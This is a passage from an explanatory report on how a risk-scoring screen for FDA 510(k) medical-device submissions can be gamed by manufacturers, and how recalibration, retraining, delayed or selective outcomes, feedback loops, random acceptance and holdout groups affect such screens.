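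Officials, rather than families, seem to have done much of the manipulation. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below the threshold. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews in a single day, all with a score of 31. The drop at 47 was larger before closely fought mayoral elections, which suggests that some politicians were using eligibility to win votes. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores. The government introduced a new formula in 2003 and kept it secret.

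Such clustering is strong evidence of a response to a published rule, but it measures only part of that response. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 added nothing to the spike at 47. Switching predicates could likewise move a device far below the threshold in one step, without adding to a spike just under it. If the FDA kept its thresholds secret, firms would aim for different scores and might produce no visible spike.

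Clustering also doesn't show whether the true risk has changed, because firms that improve their devices have the same reason to stop just past the threshold. Outcomes could show whether it has, but only with a lot of data, because the expected difference is small. Together, the 20 disguised devices in the example would have about 4.0 recalls on average, compared with the 3.6 predicted by their new scores.

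### Learning from recorded predictions

An organisation that has already used a model may be able to learn from its records how predictions affect outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when such records can be used to estimate the expected outcome for a case with features x if it had received a different prediction ŷ.

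The difficulty is that most models give the same prediction to every case with the same features. Suppose a borrower's default risk is

risk = a·x + b·ŷ

where a is the direct effect of the feature and b is the effect of the prediction, for example through the interest rate. If the lender's model sets ŷ = x and the records show that risk = 1.2x, the lender learns only that a + b = 1.2. The values could be a = 1 and b = 0.2, or the reverse. If the lender then halved every prediction, the risk would be 1.1x in the first case and 0.7x in the second, but the existing records fit both equally well.

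Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the records are enough:

- The predictions include some randomness, so that similar borrowers receive different ones.
- The model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If ŷ = x + x² and the direct effect is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
- The predictions fall into a few categories. A jump in outcomes at the boundary between two categories is then the effect of the prediction, if everything else changes smoothly there.

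The last two conditions also require that the effects of the features and the prediction add together. In tests on census data with simulated effects, a model that used the recorded predictions as an input did well when any one of the conditions held. When none held, it did worse than a model that ignored the predictions.

All these results assume that the features don't respond to the model and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. The method therefore can't detect masking or a change in who applies, and either could bias its results. The third condition relies on comparing people on either side of a threshold, and Camacho and Conover warn that sorting around the threshold invalidates that comparison. For example, to learn whether committees prevent recalls, the FDA could compare devices just below 6.0%, which it accepts quickly, with those just above, which go to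 a committee. But if makers of risky devices had moved their scores to just below 6.0%, committees would look more useful than they are.

### Monitoring a model that changes its own data

A check on a model's accuracy can mislead if people act on its predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would return without extra care, and follow-up appointments prevent half of these returns. The records then show only 15 returns, so the model appears half as accurate as it is.

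Feng and colleagues compared monitoring methods in simulations where the model became less accurate at a known time. A simple check that ignored the follow-ups was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Methods that allowed for who received follow-up were more dependable. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the model had become worse for patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the model had become worse for the others. The simulations covered only the effect of treatment. The researchers note that bias can also arise when patients join or leave a hospital because of the model, but they leave that problem for later work.

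Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study a model that its owner updates repeatedly. They estimate how strongly the population responds by making small deliberate changes to the rule. They also show that an error in one version of the model affects the data used to fit the next, so standard confidence intervals, which count only the latest sampling error, can be much too narrow.

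If the 510(k) screen's thresholds were secret, small changes to them would reveal little about the screen, because manufacturers can't respond to a change they don't know about. Introducing the screen in stages, to product groups in random order, looks more practical. The FDA would have to plan this before launch and record every score, threshold and decision from the first day.

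## What recalibration can restore and what it cannot

An organisation whose screen has become inaccurate can make a small adjustment to the scores, build a new model, or do something in between. Smaller updates need less data but correct only simple kinds of drift.

### Ways to update a screen

Several of these methods work on log-odds. A score of p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and negative for lower scores.

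| Update | What changes | Drift it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | new log-odds = a + old log-odds | The odds of the outcome rise or fall by the same factor for every case |
| Platt scaling | new log-odds = a + b · old log-odds | The scores are also too spread out or too close together |
| Isotonic regression | new score = any curve that never falls as the old score rises | The error varies along the scale, but higher scores still mean higher risk |
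| New thresholds | ℓ and h | The mix of cases, the base rate or the cost of mistakes changes |
| Retraining | the weight on each feature, and sometimes the list of features | Some features predict the outcome better or worse than before |

In the earlier example, where stricter inspections double the odds of a recall for every device, the right intercept shift is a = ln 2, or about 0.69. This shift raises a score of 10% to 18% and a score of 30% to 46%.

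Platt scaling, which medical researchers call logistic recalibration, also corrects the spread of the scores. Suppose a model scores two groups at 5% and 30% when their actual rates are 8% and 20%. Setting the slope b to 0.50 and the intercept a to −0.96 corrects both scores. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, which covers stroke patients, recommends this method where the original model may have overfitted its data.

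Isotonic regression can correct a model whose predictions are accurate below 10% but too low above that. If one group scores higher than its neighbour but has a lower actual rate, isotonic regression gives both groups the same score. For example, if equal-sized groups scored at 10% and 15% have actual rates of 12% and 8%, both get 10%.

Thresholds may need to change even when the scores are right. After the odds double, every device that used to score above 9.7% scores above the rejection threshold of 17.7%. That includes a large part of the 510(k) screen's middle band, so the FDA would have to reject far more devices or raise the threshold. If manufacturers submit more devices that score in the middle band, the committees may get too many files even if every score is accurate.

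*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* (Martin, Mamas and colleagues, 2017) describes retraining as a further step after Platt scaling. A feature's old weight β becomes b · β + δ, where δ is a separate correction for that feature. If every δ is zero, the result is just Platt scaling. Each δ must be estimated from new data, so retraining needs many more outcomes than shifting the intercept does. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood-based tests in cancer research, advises choosing an update based on how the model has deteriorated and how much new data there is.

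### The argument for periodic recalibration

The argument that periodic recalibration corrects for submitters' responses needs four premises:

1. The features still separate high-risk from low-risk submissions.
2. The organisation observes outcomes for a representative set of current cases.
3. Those outcomes arrive before submitters change their behaviour again.
4. The updated rule does not provoke a new response that undoes the update.

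If all four hold, the organisation can estimate the current risk at each score, set its thresholds accordingly, and recover most of what the screen has lost. Zhalechian and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they write that adapting the policy over time would help detect and counteract some masking.

A device regulator would have trouble getting the outcomes it needs for recalibration, since rejected devices have none and recalls can take years. Suppose, though, that the FDA learned every device's outcome the day after its decision, and that manufacturers changed their behaviour only once. Recalibration would still fail if the features no longer separated risky devices from safe ones.

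### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

Let g be an adjustment that is strictly increasing, so that a device with a higher old score always gets a higher new score. Then for any two devices,

f(x₁) > f(x₂) exactly when g(f(x₁)) > g(f(x₂))

Intercept shifts are strictly increasing functions of the score, and so is Platt scaling if its slope b is positive, so both keep the devices in the same order. They therefore cannot change the AUC, which depends only on how many pairs of devices are in the right order. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUC slightly.

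In the earlier example with five devices, doubling the odds would raise every score but leave the AUC at 0.67.

This also limits what new thresholds can do. After the doubling, a threshold of 18% selects the same devices that a threshold of 10% did before, so any decision rule based on the recalibrated scores was already available with the old ones. Recalibration gives the organisation the current risk at each score, which helps it choose among these rules, but it doesn't create a better rule.

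Recalibration can, however, change the ranking if the organisation recalibrates groups separately. Zhalechian and colleagues suggest that the FDA could calibrate scores within each medical specialty. Suppose devices from two specialties all score 10%, but the actual rates are 5% in one and 15% in the other. Separate adjustments would rank the second group above the first, and the AUC could rise. This is a limited form of retraining, since it in effect gives specialty a new weight. It would help against masking only if the disguised devices came mostly from certain specialties.

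### What happens when 600 devices mask

Suppose the FDA screens 1,000 high-risk devices, 30% of which will be recalled, and 1,000 low-risk devices, 5% of which will be recalled. One feature perfectly distinguishes the two groups. The makers of 600 high-risk devices then change that feature, so their devices look exactly like the low-risk ones.

| | Devices | With a recall | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
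| Before: look risky | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Before: look safe | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After: look risky | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| After: look safe | 1,600 | 230 | 14.4% |

Rejecting every device that looked risky prevented 300 of the 350 recalls before the masking but only 120 afterwards, and the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

With full outcome data, recalibration would raise the score of the safe-looking devices from 5% to the correct 14.4%, making the model perfectly calibrated again. But the FDA still couldn't tell which of these 1,600 devices are disguised, so rejecting the other 400 would prevent 120 recalls, as it did before the update.

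The corrected score is still useful because it would send all 1,600 devices to human reviewers. Under the 510(k) screen's thresholds, a device that scores 5% is accepted at once, while one that scores 14.4% goes to a committee. To bring the number of recalls prevented back to 300, the reviewers would have to stop 180 of the 230 devices that will have a recall, or 78%, but in the 510(k) replay they stop none. Without reviewers, the FDA would have to reject about 1,250 of the 1,600 at random, bringing its total rejections to about 1,650, up from 1,000 before the masking.

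Recalibration works much better if stricter inspections double the odds of a recall and nobody masks. The recall rate is then 46% for high-risk devices and 9.5% for low-risk ones. An intercept shift corrects both scores, and rejecting the risky-looking devices prevents 462 of 557 recalls, or 83%, which is close to the original 86%.

### When retraining can recover the loss

Retraining on the same feature would not help in the masking example. The disguised devices and the low-risk ones have identical records, so the new model would also score them all at 14.4%. Retraining can recover the loss only if the records contain another feature that still distinguishes the two groups.

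An existing feature may do this. Product type, for example, may have had a small weight because predicate recalls carried much of the same information. Once manufacturers switch to predicates without recalls, retraining could give product type more weight.

Otherwise the organisation needs a new feature. Suppose the FDA starts to record recalls of the reference devices that manufacturers cite alongside their predicates. Of the 600 disguised devices, 80% cite a reference device with a recall, compared with 10% of the low-risk devices. A retrained model can then split the 1,600 safe-looking devices into two groups:

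- 580 that cite such a reference device, of which 149 will have a recall (26%), and
- 1,020 that don't, of which 81 will have a recall (8%).

If the FDA rejects the 580 as well as the 400 that still look risky, it prevents 269 of the 350 recalls. This takes 980 rejections, slightly fewer than before the masking.

The gain lasts only as long as manufacturers keep citing those reference devices. A feature that is hard to change, such as the result of an independent test, would be more dependable, but it would make each submission more expensive to process.

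Where nobody is masking, a new feature may add little. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tests successive updates of a model that predicts the outcome of pregnancies whose location is still unknown. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On later patients, the original model scored 0.172. An intercept shift reduced this to 0.165, logistic recalibration to 0.158, refitting to 0.157, and more flexible curves for the existing features to 0.153. Adding the hormone progesterone as a new feature reduced it only slightly further, to 0.150. Recalibration accounted for almost two-thirds of the total improvement.

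Retraining can also undo some of what the old model did well. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) tested a system that screens computer-security alerts and retrains when its scores shift. On one dataset, retraining raised the share of important alerts detected from 36.1% to 40.3%. The retrained model caught 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed, but it missed 40.1% of those the original had caught and produced two and a half times as many false alarms. The system learned from labels on alerts that scored near the threshold or very high, which may not represent the rest. On two other datasets, it reduced false alarms without losing any detections. A regulator that retrains its screen should check which decisions changed, as well as the overall rate.

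### Where recalibration has worked

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score that uses 14 survey answers to estimate whether a US school student had attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted it to a 2015 national survey and applied it unchanged to the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. In 2017 the actual rate was 82.5% of the predicted rate.

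The researchers then updated the score with different amounts of new data. With 1,000 students, an intercept shift met their standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repeated trials, depending on the survey. With 2,000 students, it did so in 92% to 100%. Refitting the whole model on 250 students, of whom typically only 19 to 27 reported an attempt, lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and did worse than the intercept shift in every trial.

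Recalibration suits this case because the students had no reason to change their answers to get a better score. The survey was anonymous, and nobody used the score to make decisions about them.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, had similar results with a model of death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to patients from 2007 to 2009 and compared ways of updating it from 2010 to 2015, when the death rate was 13%, down from 18%. Shifting the intercept every quarter improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113. Refitting the model every quarter, on only about 60 deaths each time, left the Brier score at 0.118 and reduced the AUC from 0.60 to 0.57. Refitting every two years worked almost as well as recalibration. No method raised the AUC noticeably above 0.60, so even the best-calibrated version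 ranked patients poorly.

Hospitals have also used recalibration on models of other conditions:

- *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for COVID-19 patients that updates when its average calibration error exceeds 3 percentage points. All the updating methods reduced the error by about 10 points compared with the original model, and their AUCs were similar. An intercept shift did almost as well as full logistic recalibration.
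- *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* covers a model already in use at a large New York hospital system. Logistic recalibration generally improved it more than an intercept shift did, both overall and across groups of patients.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), credit models had calibration errors of 7 to 8 percentage points when applied to a later period. Recalibration removed between 64% and 93% of the error, but it used outcomes from that same later period, which a lender would not have had when making its decisions. These figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a lender could expect.

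### When recalibration does harm

Updating a model that is already well calibrated can make it worse, because the update also fits chance variation in the new data. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a simulation in which updating kept predictions accurate when the event rate rose or fell steadily. When the rate was constant, every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone. Ma and colleagues found a similar result in their 2021 survey, where the old score was already accurate and small updates only made it more erratic.

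Even a large sample can mislead if it comes from an unrepresentative period. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used data from 40 million views of online advertisements over ten days to study models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Liu recalibrated three models for each test day with data from the preceding six hours, using Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Recalibration cut the calibration error by 61% in the best case, but increased it in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the training run, and more than doubled it in the worst case.

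The problem with the six-hour samples was probably that the evening before was often a poor guide to the next day. The samples were large enough, with at least 600,000 views. In the worst case, the model's predictions were too low that evening but too high the next day, so raising them increased the error. With 12 hours of data, the number of harmful cases out of 36 fell from between 13 and 17 to between 3 and 5. A sample of 5% of those views, spread over the same 12 hours, worked nearly as well. With 24 hours of data, the number of harmful cases rose again, to between 9 and 11.

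Liu also simulated an auction in which advertisers bid according to the predictions. Recalibration changed their profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. An advertiser who knew exactly which views would lead to a click would have earned nearly twice as much, but closing that gap would take a better ranking of the views, which recalibration can't provide.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested yearly updates on about 1.35 million loans. They fitted a model to loans made before 2010 and compared ways of maintaining it until 2018. Volatility here is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error.

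| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Isotonic recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retraining every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| One retraining and two recalibrations in nine years | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error by about a quarter, but the model's performance was also less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suspect that the isotonic curves were overfitting each year's noise. With only nine years of data, the confidence intervals for volatility overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The last policy in the table also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its triggers after seeing all nine years.

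Retraining raised AUC because the old features still contained useful information about who would default, but the old weights no longer used it well. No recalibration of the scores could have produced this gain.

### Updating thresholds in digital-asset enforcement

The 510(k) proposal relies partly on an oversight committee that would adjust the thresholds. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, tested a mechanical version of that adjustment on 46,564 Bitcoin transactions labelled as lawful or illicit. The data cover 49 time steps, over which the illicit share fell from about 14% to 5%. At each step, they trained a model on the previous ten steps, chose the threshold that would have minimised losses on those data, and applied it to the next step. They weighted a missed illicit transaction 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, and repeated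 the test with a ratio of 25.

For comparison, they calculated the loss from the best threshold for each step, chosen with hindsight. They then tried to close the gap by choosing the threshold using only the latest two, three, five or seven steps.

| Threshold chosen on | Average loss, ratio of 10 | Average loss, ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten training steps | 202 | 360 |
| Last 2 steps | 222 | 443 |
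| Last 3 steps | 198 | 372 |
| Last 5 steps | 197 | 382 |
| Last 7 steps | 202 | 369 |
| The test step itself, with hindsight | 134 | 205 |

No window reduced the average loss to that of the hindsight rule. At a ratio of 10, the original rule's average loss was 69 units higher than the hindsight rule's, and the best window reduced it by only about 5. At a ratio of 25, every window increased the loss.

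The test somewhat understates how well recalibration can work. A threshold chosen with hindsight is fitted to the chance variation in each step, so no rule usable in practice could match it, even without drift. The recent steps also appear to overlap with the model's training data, where its scores would look better than on new transactions. A threshold chosen on separate recent data might have done better.

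The test also does not show that the drift was strategic. Bhatt and Sharma replayed past transactions that their model had not influenced, and they state that they do not model how offenders respond to enforcement. Some offenders may have been avoiding other monitoring at the time, but the fall in the illicit share and ordinary changes in the market could also have made the best threshold unstable. The model's AUC still averaged 0.92, so its features separated illicit from lawful transactions well. The updates probably failed because the latest few steps provided too little information about the next one, which can happen even when nobody is masking.

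## Outcomes that are missing, late or altered by the decision

An organisation can recalibrate a screen only if it knows how recent cases turned out. This was easy for the student survey, because each questionnaire also recorded the outcome. A device regulator never learns what would have happened to the devices it rejected, and it waits years to see whether the others are recalled. Its own actions may also prevent some recalls.

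### Outcomes for accepted cases only

A device that never goes on sale can't be recalled, so each update of the 510(k) screen would use only devices that the previous version let through. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to verification bias, a much older problem in medicine. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, they miss cases among the others and can misjudge how well a cheaper test works.

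The FDA's archive already lacks the roughly 5% of submissions that the agency refuses. Zhalechian and colleagues write that this doesn't affect the training of their model, because refused devices have no recalls to train on. But a model can still be wrong about devices whose outcomes nobody could record. Using the screen would also raise the missing share from about 5% to about 16% of submissions.

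Suppose 200 devices a year use a new kind of sensor. The archive has only 20 such devices, and six were recalled because one supplier delivered a faulty batch. The supplier has since fixed the fault, and the true risk is now 5%. The model scores these devices at 30%, so the screen rejects them all. When the FDA updates the model a year later, the only evidence on the sensor is still six recalls among 20 devices, so the score stays at 30%. After ten years the screen has rejected 2,000 devices, about 1,900 of which would never have been recalled.

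Updating the model can correct the opposite mistake, a score that is too low. If the true risk is 30% and the model scores the devices at 5%, all 200 go on sale, about 60 are recalled, and an update raises the score. An organisation that keeps updating its model will therefore find most of the groups it wrongly accepts, but not the ones it wrongly rejects.

Frequent updates can create more wrongly rejected groups. Suppose a type of device has a true risk of 10% and 20 submissions a year, and the FDA sets its score each year from the previous year's recalls. The score passes 17.7% if four or more of the 20 have a recall, which happens by chance in about 13% of years. The screen then rejects the whole type, so no new data arrive. The chance that this has happened is about 50% after five years and 76% after ten. Using all past years instead of only the last one would make it much less likely.

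Recalibration has a related weakness, because a curve fitted to accepted cases also has to be applied to scores for which there are no outcomes. Suppose that, because of masking, 8% of devices that score 4% are now recalled, while the recall rate for devices that score 10% is still 10%. Platt scaling fits both points with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −1.65. For a device that scores 30%, the same formula gives 13%, which is below the rejection threshold, so the updated screen would no longer reject it. But the devices that still score 30% are the ones nobody disguised, and 30% of them would still be recalled if accepted.

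### Reject inference

Lenders face the same problem, since a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. They fill in the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. The simplest is to assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted ones with the same score. A more cautious lender might assume that they would have defaulted 1.5 times as often. If 20% of accepted applicants with a given score defaulted, the lender would then count 30 defaults for every 100 people it rejected at that score. But the lender can't tell from its own data whether 1.5 is a better multiplier than 1 or 3. Repayment records from other lenders are better evidence when a rejected applicant got a similar loan elsewhere, though people who managed to do so may be safer than the rest.

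Assuming equal default rates is reasonable only if the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed a court date, and the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file.

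Statistical corrections also assume that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because decision-makers never accept the cases they think should clearly be rejected. With a fixed threshold, the assumption is false. The 510(k) screen would accept no device that scored above 17.7%, so there would be no accepted devices with similar scores to compare with the rejected ones.

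### When reviewers select too

Selection can also make the scores of accepted cases wrong. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a search-advertising system in which a model estimates the chance that an advertisement is relevant to a search. Filters then remove some advertisements before an auction. The average calibration error rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points before the filters to 7.8 to 8.1 points after them, although the model hadn't changed. The filters used information beyond the score, and the advertisements that got through were less relevant than others with similar scores.

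The researchers fitted a new isotonic curve to about 500,000 advertisements that had reached the auction stage. In a 20-day randomised test, the new curve reduced the error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. They could do this because they had relevance judgments even for advertisements that nobody saw, whereas a regulator has no comparable data for rejected devices.

Somani and colleagues also show that a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if only the score or chance determines which cases get through. Fast acceptance below 6.0% meets this condition, but committee review doesn't, because the committees read the whole file.

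Suppose 100 devices each score 8%, and eight of them would be recalled if sold. A committee refuses ten devices, including five of those eight. Of the 90 that go on sale, three are recalled, or 3.3%. An update based only on marketed devices lowers the score to 3.3%, which qualifies for fast acceptance. The next 100 such devices skip the committee, and eight are recalled. The better the committees are at spotting risky devices, the larger this error becomes. To avoid it, the FDA would have to account for the committees' refusals whenever it updated the scores.

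### What a yearly update can know

In the 510(k) archive, 71.9% of observed recalls came within four years of submission and 95.6% within nine. Both figures are probably too high, because Zhalechian and colleagues could see only the early recalls of newer devices.

Assuming that a constant share of the remaining recalls happens each year gives a rough estimate for the years in between. Under this assumption, the four-year figure implies 94% after nine years, close to the reported 95.6%. Suppose 3,000 devices from each year's submissions go on sale and 300 of them will eventually be recalled. An update on 1 January 2031 would then have the following data.

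| Year of submission | Share of eventual recalls known | Recalls known, out of 300 | Apparent recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 14% | 43 | 1.4% |
| 2029 | 38% | 113 | 3.8% |
| 2028 | 55% | 164 | 5.5% |
| 2027 | 67% | 201 | 6.7% |
| 2026 | 76% | 228 | 7.6% |

The true rate is 10% in every row. If an update counted every device without a recall as safe, devices would appear to be getting safer each year, and the update would lower the scores. The published 10.3% recall rate has a milder form of this problem. If recalls followed the same curve and the number of submissions were equal each year, the archive would contain about 83% of its devices' eventual recalls, and the full rate would be about 12.5%.

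Zhalechian and colleagues checked whether the missing late recalls affect their model. When they restricted the data to devices with a minimum follow-up of four to nine years, the AUC on the test set stayed between 0.74 and 0.76. Survival models, which account for incomplete follow-up, did about as well. These checks suggest that the ranking holds up, but they are weaker evidence about calibration, since missing recalls can lower every score without changing the order.

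Analysts can correct for delay by dividing the number of known recalls by the share that should have arrived so far. For 2030 this gives 43 / 0.14, or about 300 recalls. But chance alone could easily produce between 30 and 56 early recalls, so the estimated rate could range from 7% to 13%. The correction also assumes that new devices fail on the same timetable as old ones.

A large response could still show up early. With 3,000 submissions a year and no masking, the FDA would expect about four known recalls among the 2030 devices that got fast acceptance. If half of the would-be rejects had got into that group by masking, it would expect about 11, probably enough to raise an alarm. If only an eighth had done so, it would expect about six, and the increase from four could easily be chance.

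Manufacturers can move much faster than this. If a firm needs a month to revise a rejected application and the FDA meets its 90-day target, each attempt takes about four months. On the curve above, a device still has half of its recall risk ahead of it about 2.2 years after submission, and by then the firm could have tried six versions. Only 6% of the known recalls in the table come from 2030 submissions, so the update would mostly reflect how firms behaved several years earlier.

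Updating works better when outcomes arrive quickly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examines a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, an outcome staff soon learn. In a simulation on data from 2018 to 2023, retraining twice a year raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every quarter brought no further gain (0.892).

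### Early indicators

A regulator could update its model using outcomes that arrive sooner than recalls, such as complaints or malfunction reports, but these also depend on who reports. Suppose two types of device have the same 10% risk of malfunction, but hospitals report 60% of malfunctions for the first type and 20% for the second. A model trained on these reports would estimate the risk at 6% for the first type and 2% for the second.

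Adding more features could make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the widely shared view that investigators should give a model as much data as they can. In the hospital example, a feature that identified the customers would improve predictions of reports, but it would not help the FDA identify dangerous devices.

Early recalls are a biased indicator too, because some faults take longer to appear. A software error may show up within months, while an implant may wear out after six years. If the FDA updated the model using only first-year recalls, the screen would become stricter on devices that fail early and more lenient on those that fail late. Manufacturers may also be able to influence an early indicator, for example by settling complaints before anyone files a report. It would be safer to use such indicators to decide which devices to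 investigate than to treat them as outcomes when refitting the model.

### When a high score prevents the outcome

In the earlier hospital example, follow-up appointments reduced the number of flagged patients who returned from 30 in 100 to 15. If the hospital refits its model to these records, it will give similar patients a score of 15%. If the hospital offers follow-up only to patients who score above 20%, these patients will no longer get it, and 30 in 100 will return. The same could happen with devices if a high score led a committee to demand extra tests or a design change that prevented a recall.

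Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. They compare it to a vaccination programme that lowers the apparent risk of flu so much that vaccination seems unnecessary. Repeated updates can also make the scores swing back and forth, even if nothing else changes.

They also show that a better method can produce a worse model. In their simulation, the first model was crude, with only two possible scores, and its average error was 12.4 percentage points. A logistic regression fitted to the same kind of data would have had an error of 5.6 points. But the researchers fitted the regression after doctors had acted on the first model, and its error was 19.7 points. An organisation that compared the two models' errors would probably go back to the cruder one.

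The simulated intervention was unusually strong. It moved so much care from low-risk to high-risk patients that their order of risk could reverse. A patient with an untreated risk of 73% ended up at about 40%, while one who started at 27% rose to about 69%. The result therefore proves that updating can do this much damage, but not that it usually does.

A larger simulation used real hospital records. Akhil Vaid and colleagues worked with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, and simulated what happens when doctors act on predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three cases:

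- A model of death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity here is the share of surviving patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. As Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, reports, the researchers held the share of deaths it caught at 90%.
- A new model of death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model of kidney injury.
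- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

If the original model had correctly left 70 of every 100 survivors unflagged, a loss of 9% to 39% would reduce that number to between 43 and 64. The second result matters for any organisation that uses several screening models, because one model can damage the training data of another that predicts a different outcome. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which patients the predictions affected, since most possible corrections need this information.

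Even with such records, correcting the data is difficult. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) considers hospitals that give extra care to every patient above a fixed risk score. Evaluating the model on all patients mixes its errors with the effect of the care, while evaluating it only on untreated patients leaves out everyone with a high score. The usual correction gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble those usually treated, but it fails here because no patient above the fixed score goes untreated. Pausing the extra care for a while would give unbiased data, and so does the control group of a randomised trial, because chance decides who goes without the care. The paper's method also reweights the trial's treated group, so that the evaluation can use all of the trial's data.

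*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a trial typically takes a year or more, and that the model may be out of date by the end.

Changes in the threshold can provide some evidence of a treatment's effect without a trial. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who gets treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing similar patients on either side of the threshold can show the effect, if the analysis accounts for the influence of earlier outcomes on later thresholds. Like other comparisons around a threshold, this one is unreliable if there is masking.

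Sometimes it is better not to update a model. Scotland's health service used one version of its model of emergency hospital admissions from 2013 to 2023 without refitting it, although it recalculated patients' scores every month. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built the replacement, which they describe in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They tested a model fitted to data up to 2014 on patients from 2015 to 2017 and found no significant loss of accuracy. However, family doctors could already see the old score during those years, so some patients may have avoided hospital because of it.

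### Accepting some cases at random

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to accept a few of the cases that the rule would reject. In the sensor example, suppose the FDA had randomly chosen 20 of the 200 devices and let them go on sale. On average, one would have been recalled. The record would then contain seven recalls among 40 devices, or 17.5%, just below the rejection threshold, and the committees could start to look at the rest.

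The whole screen would reject about 363 of 3,000 submissions a year. Accepting a random tenth of those would put about 36 more devices on sale each year, ten of which would have a recall. At the published cost of about $17 million per recall, the FDA would give up about $170 million of the projected $1.7 billion in annual savings. After five years, it would have about 180 randomly accepted devices, enough to estimate the recall rate among devices the rule would reject to within about 7 percentage points, once the recalls had occurred.

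The FDA could reduce the harm by accepting more devices just above the threshold and fewer with very high scores. It would then weight each outcome by one divided by the device's chance of acceptance. A device with a 5% chance would count as 20 devices, so a few recalls among the highest-scoring devices could change the estimates a lot.

Random acceptance may also attract more risky devices. A manufacturer that knows the screen will reject its device has no reason to submit it. With a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting becomes worthwhile if clearance is worth more than ten times what the application costs. Fixing the number rather than the share of random acceptances in advance would at least stop the number of risky devices on the market from growing with submissions.

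### Holding out a group

Instead of overruling some of the model's rejections, an organisation can leave a random group of cases unscored and handle them as it did before it had the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out how large this group should be. Its example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin can reduce the risk but has a small risk of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Women in the held-out group would get the best care available without a score, and analysts would fit the next version of the model to these women's records.

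In simplified form, the total cost is

cost = k · n + a · N / √n

The number of people held out is n, and each of them loses k by having no score. N people will rely on the updated model, whose errors shrink with the square root of n, and the weight a measures how much those errors matter. The best n and the total loss both grow in proportion to N^(2/3). If the population is eight times as large, the held-out group should be four times as large, so the share of people held out is halved. Small programmes therefore have to hold out a larger share of their cases.

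Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend leaving some people without a useful score, though this may seem unethical. They argue that the alternatives expose everybody to a biased score, so the total harm from those alternatives grows in proportion to N.

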